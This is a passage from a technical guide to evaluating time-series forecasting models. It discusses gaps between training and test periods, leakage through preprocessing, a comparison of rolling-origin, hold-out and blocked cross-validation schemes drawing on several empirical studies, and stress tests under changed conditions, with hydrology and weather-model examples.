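where $H$ is the time an answer takes to arrive and $\tau$ is the memory scale, here the time in which the autocorrelation halves. At a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring days, $\tau$ is 6.6 days. With $H$ at seven days, the rule gives 20 to 27 days between the last training origin and the first validation origin. The last training origin moves back to between 4 and 11 December, at a cost of at most 20 of the 2,158 training examples. Li's proof defines $\tau$ slightly differently, as the time in which a bound on the dependence falls to 37%. If the autocorrelation is a fair guide to that, the gap would be 26 to 35 days, which is hardly a greater sacrifice in a ten-year record.

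Only the $H$ part is necessary when all training data come first, because a model in real use would also have learned from the latest days with known answers. The additional margin keeps the first weeks of scoring from being unusually easy, which matters for a one-month test but very little for a two-year one. In blocked cross-validation, where some training data come after the test block, the whole margin helps prevent leakage.

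A fixed gap is simpler but may not suit every series. *MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark of hourly data, leaves 168 hours (one week) between neighbouring periods in all its datasets. That gap is ample if the memory scale is a few hours, but too short by Li's rule if the memory scale is itself a week. If the memory scale is four months, the rule requires a gap of 8 to 12 months plus $H$, which is too long for a short record.

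A wider gap can also change the result by changing which dates qualify for scoring. Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, used home sensors to predict people's behaviour over the next five days. They measured how much a 20-day block of history improved predictions beyond those based on the person's usual behaviour, moving the block from 5 to 40 days into the past. With a 40-day gap between training and test data, the improvement in log-likelihood fell from 0.285 to 0.112 over that range. With a 120-day gap, it fell from 0.117 to −0.050, which made older history look useless. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the difference to the loss of eligible test dates. Anyone who compares several gaps should therefore score them all on the same dates.

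### Repeated measurements of the same person or machine

No gap of practical length makes two records of the same person independent. In the home-sensor study, among people who lived alone, information about their current state fell by 59% over 60 days. But a classifier could still identify about 63% of them from sensor readings 180 days old, compared with about 2% by guessing.

This is a problem if the model will serve new homes, in which case the test set needs both later dates and homes that are absent from training. A model that will serve the same homes may legitimately learn their habits. The same applies to machines.

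Records under different names in a dataset can also contain the same data. Mahmood and colleagues had 87 personal records from 44 shared homes, and the motion readings of all 43 pairs of housemates were identical. They kept one record per home. If they had put one housemate in the training set and the other in the test set, the model would have trained on the test readings, regardless of the gap.

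Related series also need a common cut date. Mahmood and colleagues cut each record 60% of the way through, so one home's training dates could be another's test dates. A heatwave that affected both homes could then appear in both the training and test data. The *Cisco Time Series Model Technical Report* (2025) describes a stricter test for computer-monitoring data, where many series move together. All test dates come after the last training or validation date, and the test series are new to the model.

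### Fit the preprocessing on training data alone

Scaling is the simplest case. *Forecasting Multivariate Time Series under Predictive Heterogeneity* (2026) calculates the mean $\mu_{\text{train}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ of each variable from the training period and applies

$$\tilde{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \mu_{\text{train}}}{\sigma_{\text{train}}}$$

to all three periods. It also fills missing values with the training mean. If the town's demand is 10% higher in 2024 than in training, the scaled test inputs will be higher too, just as they would be in real use.

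Some studies scale each period by its own statistics instead. *AnomaMind* (2026), which describes an anomaly-detection system, follows earlier work in scaling its training and test halves separately. This would remove the 10% rise before the data reached the model, along with some of the distribution shift that a later test period could reveal. The system also fills missing values by interpolating between the readings on either side, so an input can depend on a later reading. This may be reasonable for examining a finished record, but it gives a poor estimate of live performance.

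A safer way to fill a short gap is to repeat the last known value. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) does this and records which values were missing, so that it can exclude filled-in targets from both the training loss and the score. It also scales each input window by its own mean and standard deviation, so it needs no statistics from other periods. Koumar and colleagues advise against filling long outages, such as the one of almost 16 days in their network data, and suggest leaving them out.

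Feature selection should also use only training data. If the water company tests 200 weather variables against demand for 2016 to 2025 and keeps the best ten, the selection depends partly on the test years. A centred moving average leaks future data less obviously. Its smoothed value for 31 December includes demand in January. *MarathonTS* uses only training data even to choose the window length and the thresholds for later tasks. Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 shops from those present in the training period. Steps that estimate nothing from the data, such as labelling each date with its weekday, can safely cover the whole record.

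If the modeller also runs cross-validation inside the training period, each round needs its own scaling and feature selection, fitted on that round's training data. *4Cast Lab* (2026) presents an open-source forecasting app that applies the same gap before each validation block as before the final test. It also warns users who choose a random split for dated data or include an input that reproduces the target by itself.

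### Freeze everything before scoring

The modeller uses the validation period to make the remaining choices. Mahmood and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the penalty for a ridge regression. One predicted each training row from the others, and the other used separate validation data. Neighbouring rows were so alike that the first method gave penalties of about 1, against 62 to 127 for the second. In all eight comparisons, the second method's squared errors on the test data were lower, by 3.7% to 25.1%.

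Candidate models with different input windows should also be trained on the same origins, because otherwise those with shorter windows get extra examples. Zhang and colleagues did this when they compared window lengths, using only origins with enough history for the longest window. If the water company tries windows of 14, 28 and 56 days, the first training origin for all three should be 25 February 2016.

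Before scoring, the modeller fixes and records the parameters, scaling, features, thresholds, dates and error measure. During the test, the model may still receive new readings as inputs, but its parameters do not change. A forecast made on 1 March 2024, for example, uses demand up to that day. Zhang and colleagues followed this rule and did not refit on the validation data before the test. Refitting at that point is also possible, but it must be planned from the start.

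Automated checks can catch mistakes in the dates. Mahmood and colleagues checked for examples in the wrong period, targets among the inputs, and averages that included later data, and found none. When they shuffled the targets so that history could no longer predict them, the apparent benefit of recent history fell from 0.28 to almost zero. But these checks covered only the final prediction step. In an earlier stage, where the model learned from unlabelled data, some training blocks overlapped with the targets, and the team had to correct that experiment separately.

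## One test period or several

Testing on several periods makes a score depend less on whether one year was unusually easy or hard. But more test periods leave less of the record for training, unless the modeller also trains on data from after a test period. Researchers disagree about which of these does more harm.

### The usual schemes

Suppose the water company has data for 2016 to 2025 and has already chosen its model's settings. Holding out the last year requires one training run, on the data from 2016 to 2024. Testing on 2025 then shows how well a model installed at the start of that year would have performed without being retrained.

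In the expanding version of rolling-origin evaluation, the company trains on 2016 to 2021 and tests on 2022, then adds 2022 to the training data and tests on 2023, and continues until it has tested on 2025. These four runs show how well retraining every winter on all past data would have worked. In the sliding version, each run trains only on the latest six years, so the company drops 2016 when it adds 2022. This suits a company that plans to discard old data because its customers' habits have changed. Every run also has the same amount of training data, so differences between the yearly scores can't be due to training set size.

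A less common version scores each model on all later dates. The model trained up to 2021 forecasts 2022 to 2025, the one trained up to 2022 forecasts 2023 to 2025, and so on. Schnaubelt notes that recent dates count several times, which is an advantage if they best represent the future. The drawback is that some of those scores come from models trained only on very early data.

Repeated hold-out picks the origins at random. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2020), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, drew ten origins in each series, trained on the 60% of the record before each one and tested on the next 10%. For the water company, that means six years of training and a one-year test that starts anywhere between January 2022 and January 2025. The result no longer depends on a single cut date. But the ten test years overlap, so together they contain at most four years of data, and they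 cover those years unevenly. Each draw has a one-in-three chance of including 1 July 2023 and almost no chance of including the last week of 2025.

For blocked cross-validation, the company could split its record into five two-year blocks and test on each in turn with a model trained on the other eight years. Every date gets a score, and every run has plenty of training data. The scores measure how well this type of model predicts unseen dates from the same era, but not how the company would have fared at the time, since the model that predicts 2016 and 2017 trains entirely on later years. Only the last of the five runs trains entirely on earlier years, as a real forecast must, and it is the same as a hold-out test on 2024 and 2025.

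A modeller can also discard data around each test block. In the version that Li describes, known in finance as purging with an embargo, the modeller drops the $H$ days before the block because their answers arrive during it. The modeller also drops $H + h$ days after the block. The block's last answers arrive during the first $H$ days, and the other $h$ days let the autocorrelation fade. With $H$ at seven days and $h$ at 20, this removes 34 days around a block, or about 1% of the record. Another variant tests on every combination of blocks, which takes more computation. Testing on two of the five blocks at a time requires ten runs and gives a range of scores instead of one average, but each run trains on only six years.

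### A limit that applies to every scheme

Li describes any of these schemes with three numbers. The smallest training share, $\alpha$, is the share of the record used by the run with the least training data. The tested share, $\beta$, is the share that all the test periods cover together. The future share, $\Lambda$, is the largest share of the record that any run takes as training data from after its earliest test date. They always satisfy

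$$\alpha + \beta \le 1 + \Lambda.$$

If the training share and the tested share add up to more than the whole record, some run must train on data from after its test period, and that later data must make up a share of the record at least as large as the excess.

To prove the limit, number the dates from 1 to $T$ and let $p$ be the earliest date that any run tests. All tests lie between $p$ and $T$, so at most $(1-\beta)T$ dates come before $p$. A run that tests date $p$ trains on at least $\alpha T$ dates, of which at most $(1-\beta)T$ are earlier than $p$. At least $(\alpha + \beta - 1)T$ must therefore be later than $p$, so $\Lambda \ge \alpha + \beta - 1$. The proof requires no assumptions about the data or the model, and the limit holds however the dates are arranged.

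For ten years of data, leaving out any gaps, the numbers are:

| Scheme | Smallest training share $\alpha$ | Mean training share | Tested share $\beta$ | Future share $\Lambda$ | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out on the last year | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Four yearly tests, expanding | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| Four yearly tests, sliding | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| Repeated hold-out | 0.6 | 0.6 | up to 0.4 | 0 | 10 |
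| Blocked cross-validation, five blocks | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 5 |

When every run is chronological, $\Lambda$ is zero and $\alpha + \beta$ can't exceed 1. If the company tests on half of its record, at least one run has to train on five years of data or less. Blocked cross-validation raises $\alpha + \beta$ to $0.8 + 1 = 1.8$ and uses 0.8 of future data, exactly the minimum the inequality allows.

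A hold-out on the last four years would have the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the four expanding tests. Retraining every year raises only the mean training share, from 0.6 to 0.75. For $m$ test periods of equal length, Li shows that the mean share in a chronological scheme is at most

$$1 - \frac{m+1}{2m}\,\beta.$$

Retraining monthly instead of yearly would take 48 runs and raise the mean share from 0.75 to about 0.80, the most that any number of runs could achieve with $\beta$ at 0.4. Testing the entire record chronologically would leave no training data for the first test period, and the mean share would fall below one half.

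### Less training data or fewer test dates

The company will eventually want to know the error of a model trained on all ten years. Runs that train on less data usually give too pessimistic an answer, while a short test period gives an imprecise one. Li combines the two effects for chronological schemes. If $L(n)$ is the expected error after training on $n$ observations, and conditions do not change, the mean squared error of the estimate is at least

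$$\Bigl[L\bigl((1-\tfrac{\beta}{2})T\bigr) - L(T)\Bigr]^2 + \frac{c\,\sigma_\infty^2}{\beta T},$$

where $\sigma_\infty^2$ is the variance of the daily errors after allowing for autocorrelation and $c$ is a positive constant. Testing on more of the record raises the first term and lowers the second, so no choice of $\beta$ makes both disappear.

An invented example shows their relative size. Suppose the water company's error after training on $n$ years is $6.3 + 3/n$ percent, or 6.6% for ten years. As before, the daily errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring days.

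| Scheme | Pessimism from training on less data | Standard error from limited test dates | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out on the last year | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Four yearly tests, expanding | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Blocked cross-validation, five blocks | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In this example, the single hold-out is by far the worst because one year contains so little independent information. Blocked cross-validation is the best, but the example assumes that every year follows the same rules, which is the assumption most favourable to it.

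Using several test periods also reveals differences between scores that an average would hide. Li recommends reporting each run's score next to its amount of training data. If the scores improve steadily as the training data grow, the company can estimate how a model trained on the full record would perform. If one year's score is far worse than the others, the company can look for the reason.

### Why distance does not settle the matter

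By the earlier bound on leakage, the future data in blocked cross-validation leak little if they are far enough from the test dates. But leaving that gap removes dates from the training data. Li proves that if every run trains on at least a share $\alpha$ of the dates, any scheme that trains on the future must use some future data within $(1-\alpha)T$ of a test date. This is because all the dates between a test date and the next later training date are missing from that run's training data, and at most $(1-\alpha)T$ dates can be missing. If the company's series has a long memory and needs $h$ to be a full year, its smallest training share falls from 0.8 to about 0.7. If the memory is long enough, the modeller must either accept the leak or discard most of the data.

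Distance also does not help when conditions change, as in the city that switched to electric heating. The bound compares the model's loss with the loss it would have if its later training data were replaced by an independent copy with the same statistical properties, and that copy would also come from a city with electric heating. The bound therefore limits what the model can learn about particular test dates, but not about the era.

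### When even shuffling is valid

An autoregressive model predicts a series from its own latest values. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, showed that modellers can use ordinary shuffled cross-validation for purely autoregressive models if their errors are uncorrelated. Uncorrelated errors suggest that the inputs already contain what past values can show about the next one, and that the rest is noise. The noise on 10 June is then unrelated to the noise on 11 June, so training on one of those days does not make the other easier to predict.

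Cerqueira and colleagues describe a simulation that used three stationary processes and 1,000 artificial series of 200 values from each. Cross-validation estimated the error more accurately than a hold-out, provided that the model had the right form. Li's explanation is that the observations are still dependent, but this kind of model can't exploit the dependence.

Many practical forecasts, including the water company's week-ahead ones, do not meet this condition. Modellers can check it with Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar*, a function that cross-validates an autoregressive model and applies a Ljung–Box test for correlation left in the errors. According to the help page, which Quantargo reproduces in *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, a significant result means that the cross-validated score may be too low and that modellers should not use it. A non-significant result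 is weaker evidence, because a short series may not have enough data to reveal the correlation.

Lusompa (2025) disputes the broader claim that such models escape the problem, showing that cross-validation is still biased in general for vector autoregressions, which predict several series from one another's past, and for models whose errors are unpredictable from the past. A slightly biased estimate from the whole record can still be closer to the truth than an unbiased one from a single year, so this bias alone does not favour a hold-out. But it is a reason not to shuffle the data just because a Ljung–Box test finds no autocorrelation in the residuals. Using blocks instead takes no more computing and avoids most of the risk.

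### Artificial series with known changes

The simulation by Bergmeir and colleagues used stationary series. Schnaubelt asked what happens when the process changes slowly, and generated artificial series to control what changed. Each kind of change had 1,000 series of 10,000 values, and the models predicted the next value from the previous five. Each validation scheme estimated the model's error from the first 80% of a series. Schnaubelt then trained the model on that whole 80%, scored it on the last 20%, and treated this score as the true error.

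The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, of each scheme's estimates of the share of variance that linear regression fails to explain. All schemes except the hold-out used ten runs.

| What changed | Hold-out on last 10% | Shuffled | Blocked | Expanding | All later dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The average level jumped | 10.9 | 26.0 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 15.3 |
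| Dependence on past values weakened steadily | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Dependence on past values jumped at random | 7.3 | 17.9 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| Dependence on past values rose and fell in cycles | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| The noise shrank steadily | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Cross-validation did best when the relationship between past and future values stayed the same or changed in cycles. Chronological schemes did better when the relationship shifted permanently. Several test periods were not always better than one. When the relationship jumped at random, the single hold-out gave the best estimates because its test data were closest to the future.

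Schnaubelt explains the pattern with an approximation for a model that uses only the latest value. Let $\varphi_t$ be the strength of the dependence on that value in the middle of the training data, $\varphi_v$ its strength at the time of scoring, and $n$ the number of training values. Apart from a correction for changes within the training data, the share of variance explained is roughly

$$R^2 \approx \varphi_v^2 - (\varphi_v - \varphi_t)^2 - \frac{1 - \varphi_t^2}{n}.$$

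The middle term is the error from having learned an outdated relationship, and the last is the error from having little training data. Suppose the dependence weakens from 0.5 to 0.45. The outdated relationship then adds 0.0025 to the error, and with 300 training values the shortage of data adds the same amount. The modeller should worry more about the amount of training data if there are fewer than 300 values, and more about its age if there are many more.

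The simulation results are consistent with this. When the dependence weakened by 10% over the record, cross-validation gave the best estimates for series shorter than about 2,000 values, and the single hold-out gave the best for the longest series. In series of 10,000 values, the schemes with several runs were about equally good until the decline reached 6%. Chronological schemes with several runs were best between 6% and 18%, and the single hold-out was best beyond that. Few modellers know the rate of change in their data this precisely, so these thresholds are more useful as a guide to the direction of the effect than as a rule.

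The series became harder to predict as the dependence weakened, so every scheme underestimated the unexplained share of variance on average. Blocked cross-validation underestimated it by 0.030, and the version that scores all later dates underestimated it by 0.015.

Schnaubelt also ran the comparison on real stock prices from 1990 to 2015. Each of the 1,000 samples covered 250 companies over 1,000 trading days, and the models predicted whether a share would beat that day's median return. For random forests, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 1.04 percentage points with shuffling, 0.68 with blocked cross-validation, 0.65 with a hold-out on the last 10%, and 0.53 with the version that scores all later dates. These differences matter because models for this kind of task are typically right only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

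### Real series from many fields

Cerqueira and colleagues thought that earlier comparisons had been unfair to chronological testing. Those studies compared the average of several cross-validation runs with a single hold-out, and most of their series were artificial and stationary. When Cerqueira and colleagues repeated the simulation on stationary series with more evaluation schemes, rolling-origin tests often estimated the error more accurately than cross-validation did.

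Their main experiment used 174 real series from finance, physics, economics, energy and meteorology, each with about 500 to 4,000 values. According to a statistical test, 97 were stationary and 77 non-stationary. The team again used autoregressive models. They applied 11 validation schemes to the first 70% of each series, then retrained the model on all of that 70% and treated its error on the last 30% as the true error.

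On the stationary series, blocked cross-validation estimated performance most accurately on average, and it was significantly better than repeated hold-out. On the non-stationary series, repeated hold-out was significantly better than every other scheme, and the blocked forms of cross-validation came next. Shuffled cross-validation came last there and tended to be too optimistic, whereas most schemes were too pessimistic. Repeated hold-out beat the single hold-out on both groups of series.

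These results are average ranks, so they show which scheme tended to come closer but not by how much. The ranks also varied widely between series. Across all 174 series, blocked cross-validation ranked first most often, even though Cerqueira and colleagues recommend repeated hold-out for the non-stationary ones.

### A hundred groundwater wells

Doll, Liesch and colleagues reached a different conclusion about non-stationary series in *Validation strategies for deep learning-based groundwater level time series prediction* (2026). They studied weekly water levels from 100 monitoring wells in the German state of Brandenburg, from the end of 1990 to the end of 2020. They chose 50 wells at random from those classed as stationary by two statistical tests, and 50 from the rest.

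The models predicted each week's water level from the previous 52 weeks of rainfall, temperature and humidity. They were not autoregressive, meaning they took no past water levels as input, so they can project levels decades ahead from climate scenarios. The team used two neural networks, an LSTM and a one-dimensional convolutional network, which detects short patterns along the series. They trained ten copies of each from different random starting points and took the median prediction.

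The team set aside the last 20% of each record, about six years, to measure the networks' true error, and used the other 24 years to compare three schemes. The single hold-out trained on the first 80% of those years and tested on the rest, roughly 2010 to 2014. Blocked cross-validation used five blocks, each as long as that test period. Repeated hold-out used five random origins, with 60% of the 24 years for training and the next 10% for testing. The team also used each scheme to choose how long to train, then retrained the networks on all 24 years for that long and measured their error on the last six.

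The estimation error is the absolute difference between the error that a scheme predicted and the error that the retrained model actually made. These are the medians in metres:

| Wells | Network | Blocked cross-validation | Repeated hold-out | Single hold-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | Convolutional | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| All 100 | LSTM | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 50 stationary | Convolutional | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
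| 50 stationary | LSTM | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 50 non-stationary | Convolutional | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 50 non-stationary | LSTM | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The models' actual errors had a median of about 0.15 m. Blocked cross-validation's estimates of those errors were typically off by a fifth of that, and the single hold-out's by a third or more. Blocked cross-validation had the lowest median, or tied for the lowest, in every row. Some of the differences are only a centimetre, the precision of the published figures, so the order of the other two schemes for the LSTM on stationary wells means little.

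A single test period can give a misleading error estimate, as one stationary well shows. Its water level was often higher in 2010 to 2014 than before, and the LSTM predicted those years badly. The single hold-out tested only on those years, and its estimate of the later error was off by 0.12 m. Repeated hold-out was off by 0.06 m and blocked cross-validation by 0.03 m, because they averaged the unusual years with others.

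This comparison does not isolate the effect of chronological order. The single hold-out is the same run as the fifth block of the cross-validation, so the blocked scheme includes it and adds four more test periods. The random origins of the repeated hold-out all fell in the later part of the 24 years, and its test periods were half as long. Doll and colleagues attribute the better estimates to the number of test periods. They did not include an expanding rolling-origin evaluation with several long test periods, which would have been a stronger competitor.

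On the non-stationary wells, blocked cross-validation and repeated hold-out understated the later error by 0.03 to 0.06 m on average, whereas the single hold-out overstated it by 0.04 to 0.05 m. The worst misses exceeded half a metre under all three schemes but were slightly smaller under the single hold-out. For someone planning a water supply, an estimate that is usually close but sometimes far too optimistic may be worse than a cautious one.

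The choice of scheme barely affected the final models. Their median error on the last six years was 0.14 to 0.15 m whichever scheme the team used to set the length of training. A better scheme did give the team a more accurate idea of how good the model was.

### Why the studies disagree

All of these studies advise against relying on a single hold-out when a series is stationary. Both Schnaubelt and Cerqueira et al. found shuffling risky when a series is not stationary, and the studies disagree about whether blocked cross-validation or a repeated chronological test is better in that case.

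Some of it probably comes from the inputs. An autoregressive model takes the latest values of the series as input, so it can follow a slow rise in the level even if it never learned the cause. The groundwater models used only weather data. Doll and colleagues attribute the models' largest errors to trends and sudden changes that the weather data could not explain. Testing such a model on many different periods gives a better idea of how often these changes occur. The inputs also affect leakage. In an autoregressive dataset, a test value that the model has to predict can appear among the inputs of a neighbouring training example. This can't happen when all the inputs are weather readings, although neighbouring examples still share most of their weather history.

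The kind of change is probably more important. "Non-stationary" only means that a test found some change, and Schnaubelt found that the best scheme depends on the kind. The series from one non-stationary well rose to a peak in the mid-1990s, fell until 2008 and then returned to its earlier level within a few years. Old data are still useful for a series like that, as they were for Schnaubelt's cyclical series, where cross-validation also did best. A stock market in which traders gradually remove a pattern is closer to the series whose relationships weakened and did not recover. The studies also used different statistical tests, so a series that Cerqueira and colleagues classed as stationary might have counted as non-stationary in the groundwater study.

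All three studies treated the error on one final stretch of each series as the true error. That stretch is a reasonable stand-in for the future, but it is a single hold-out and can be unusual. This matters most for the wells, which are all in one region and share the same last six years. An odd spell of weather could have affected many of them at once, so the 100 wells provide less evidence than 100 independent trials would.

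The choice of error measure does not seem to explain the difference. Schnaubelt used mean squared errors, which give large misses more weight than the medians in the groundwater study do. Recalculating the groundwater results for non-stationary wells with squared errors does not change the order of the methods. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the root-mean-square estimation error is about 0.15 to 0.16 m for blocked cross-validation, 0.17 to 0.18 m for repeated hold-out and 0.19 to 0.20 m for the single hold-out.

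### Choosing a scheme

A chronological test must match how the model will be used to show how well it will perform. One or more long hold-outs suit a model that will run unchanged. If the model will be retrained regularly, the test should use rolling origins, with an expanding training window if retraining keeps old data and a sliding window if it drops them.

Choosing between models is a different task from estimating their error, as Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021) stress in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*. A scheme that makes every model look 10% worse than it is can still pick the right one. Schnaubelt therefore gives more weight to low variance when selecting a model and to low bias when reporting an error. Blocked cross-validation with gaps usually works better for selection if the relationships in the data seem stable or cyclical, or if the record is short. If the relationships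 are moving steadily in one direction, rolling origins are safer.

The modeller can test for such movement directly. With ten years of data, the water company could train two models of the same type for each test year from 2020 to 2023. The first would train on the four years before the test year, and the second on the two years before and the two years after, with gaps on both sides, so both would have about the same amount of training data. If the second model is clearly better in most years, data from after the test year contain information that a live forecaster would not have, and the company should select its settings with rolling origins. If the two are about equal, it can use blocked cross-validation and benefit from the larger number of test dates. With only four test years, a small difference should not decide the choice.

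Neither scheme uses the final test period to select the model. The water company could run blocked cross-validation on 2016 to 2023, instead of validating only on 2022 and 2023, and still test the chosen model on 2024 and 2025.

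## Choosing a stress-test period

The water company can split its data chronologically and correctly and still not learn how its model performs in a drought, because 2024 and 2025 may have been ordinary years.

An average over an ordinary period can also hide a failure. Suppose the company's model has an error of 6% in normal weeks and 12% in drought weeks, and one week in ten falls in a drought. The average error is 6.6%, which is within the 7% limit for the pumps, but the error during droughts is well above it.

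Sometimes the later period differs from the earlier one by chance. Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, studied rivers in southeast Australia, where the 1980s were mostly wetter than average and the last years of the record, up to 2006, were much drier. A modeller who split those records by date would have run a drought test without planning to, and might have mistaken the score for a typical one if they hadn't checked the weather.

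### By date or by conditions

A test period chosen by date contains easy and hard days in the proportion they occurred. Its average error is therefore a fair guide to the model's error in the next period, if that period resembles the test period.

A stress-test period chosen for its conditions can support a claim about how a model performs when conditions change, but only for changes of that kind. If a lender trains a model of loan defaults on calm years and tests it on a recession, the result shows how the model performs in a recession like that one. The result is a poor estimate of the model's average error over the next decade, because that average also depends on how often recessions occur.

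Choosing the most severe period can conflict with keeping the splits in chronological order. If the worst drought came early in the record, a model can only be tested on it after training on later years. Such a test is still evidence of how the model responds to dry weather, but it breaks chronological order. A drought after the training period is therefore the better choice when the record has one.

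### Klemeš's scheme

Klemeš proposed in 1986 that the difficulty of the test should match the difficulty of the task. For a river model, two things make the task harder. The model may have to work in a catchment where nobody has measured the flow, and it may have to work under conditions unlike those in the record. *Operational validation and intercomparison of different types of hydrological models*, which applied the scheme to three models and three catchments in Zimbabwe, distinguishes uses in the same way. The combinations give four tests:

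| Intended use | Similar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Same catchment | Split-sample test: fit on one part of the record, test on another | Differential split-sample test: fit on one climate, test on a contrasting one |
| Catchment without flow records | Proxy-basin test: fit on one catchment, test on another | Proxy-basin differential split-sample test: change both at once |

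The differential test should run in the direction of the expected change, so planners who want to use the model in a drier future should fit it to wet years and test it on dry ones. The test in the bottom row also applies outside hydrology. For example, a home-sensor model that will serve new homes during a heatwave should be tested on heatwave data from homes absent from its training data.

Klemeš called the power of these tests "rather modest" and warned that passing them is necessary but not sufficient. A model that passes may still fail in the next drought, because that drought may be longer or hotter than any in the record, or because two errors that happened to cancel in the test drought may not cancel again.

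### Every pair of decades in 216 catchments

Hydrologists usually run the differential test on two or three contrasting periods. Coron and colleagues point out that choosing these periods requires knowing in advance which condition matters. The driest period may not be the warmest, so tests of rainfall and temperature often use different dates, which makes the results hard to compare.

They therefore moved a ten-year window along each record one year at a time, fitted a model to each window, and tested it on every window that did not overlap. In most of the 216 catchments this gave 156 tests per model, and in half of these the test window came before the window used for fitting. The three models convert daily rainfall and potential evaporation (what would evaporate if water were unlimited) into river flow by representing the catchment as a few connected stores of water.

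A high error in a test decade may only mean that the decade was hard to model. To allow for this, Coron and colleagues compared each result with that of the same model fitted to the test decade itself. If $\varepsilon_{D\to R}$ is the error in decade $R$ of a model fitted to decade $D$, the loss from moving the model is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{D\to R}}{\varepsilon_{R\to R}} - 1.$$

A loss of 0.2 means 20% more error than the model could have achieved in that decade. This benchmark works for models with few parameters. A large neural network fitted to the test decade might memorise the data, so its benchmark would have to come from blocked cross-validation within that decade.

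These were the typical losses:

| Model | Fitted parameters | Similar average rainfall | Fitting decade 15% wetter than test decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR4J | 4 | 18% | 30% |
| MORDOR6 | 6 | 18% | 40% |
| SIMHYD | 7 | 20% | 30% |

Moving a model to another decade with the same average rainfall raised its error by almost a fifth. When average rainfall differed, error rose by a further 10 to 22 percentage points, and only this further increase is associated with the change in rainfall. Error rose less when models moved from dry decades to wet ones.

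Errors showed no comparable pattern with temperature or potential evaporation. Coron and colleagues attribute this to the region, where water limits river flow more than heat does, so the result may not apply to a snow-fed alpine river, for example.

Models fitted in wetter decades overestimated total runoff in drier ones, and models fitted in drier decades underestimated it in wetter ones. The bias was around 20% when average rainfall differed by 10% to 20% and potential evaporation by 1% to 2%. Overestimation is the more dangerous error for water planners, because it leads them to plan for more water than they will have.

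The effect of the fitting decade differed greatly between catchments. On the Rose River, the simulated flows were much the same whichever decade the model was fitted to. On Pranjip Creek, they ranged widely, and ranking them gave almost exactly the same order as ranking the fitting decades by wetness. The largest failures tended to occur in catchments where little of the rain reaches the river, but Coron and colleagues found no characteristic that reliably predicted them, so a good result on one river is weak evidence about another.

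The 156 tests in a catchment also provide less evidence than 156 independent tests would. A 33-year record has room for only three non-overlapping decades, so many of the tests repeat nearly the same comparison.

### What a failed test shows

Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2016) argue in *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions* that rejecting a model for failing a required stress test is often too hasty. They combined five model structures (sets of equations without fixed parameter values) with 86 Australian catchments, giving 430 cases.

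In the usual differential test, modellers pick one set of parameters using one period and test it on another with a different climate. Fowler and colleagues instead searched for all the Pareto-optimal sets, meaning those that no other set can beat in one climate without doing worse in another. If the search found workable parameters that the usual calibration had missed, they counted the model's failure in the usual test as a false negative.

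| Pass mark | Failures in the usual test | False negatives | Remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 282 | 155 (55%) | 127 |
| Higher | 347 | 120 (35%) | 227 |

Failing a drought stress test is evidence against the fitted model and the fitting method, but it does not show that the model's equations cannot describe a drought. This distinction matters to a researcher deciding whether to abandon a model structure. A company about to install the fitted model should still count the failure against it, because better parameters that nobody has found will not help the company.

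A modeller might not have been able to avoid the failures classed as false negatives, because the search used data from both climates, and someone preparing for a future drought has data from only one. Fowler and colleagues say they were assessing existing methods, not proposing a new way to calibrate. They also name data errors as a possible cause of the remaining failures.

If the model fails the stress test, the modeller can try a more varied training period or a different fitting criterion. The revised model then needs a new stress-test period, because the result from the first one guided the revision, which makes it a validation period.

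### Withholding the extremes from training

A modeller can create a stress test by removing the strongest events from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as input. The "gray swans" in the title are physically possible events too rare to appear in the training data.

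The full training set was ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather, for 1979 to 2015. In one reduced version, the team removed every time step with a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which excluded nearly all cyclones of Category 3 or above. This removed a quarter of the data, which could by itself have made the results worse. As a control, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

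The control networks did about as well as those trained on everything. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all their pressure forecasts fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The networks trained without any strong storms predicted pressures above 980 hectopascals, about the strength of a Category 3 storm. When a forecast began with a cyclone that was already strong, these networks predicted that it would weaken.

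But all three kinds of network scored about equally well on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. A chronological test on 2018 to 2023 with the standard scores would not have shown that some of the networks could not predict a Category 5 storm.

Removing strong storms from only one ocean reduced performance less. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms matched the version trained on all the data on 3 of the 13 test storms there, so they had probably learned something from storms elsewhere. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics remained in every training set but did not help, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the different physics of those systems.

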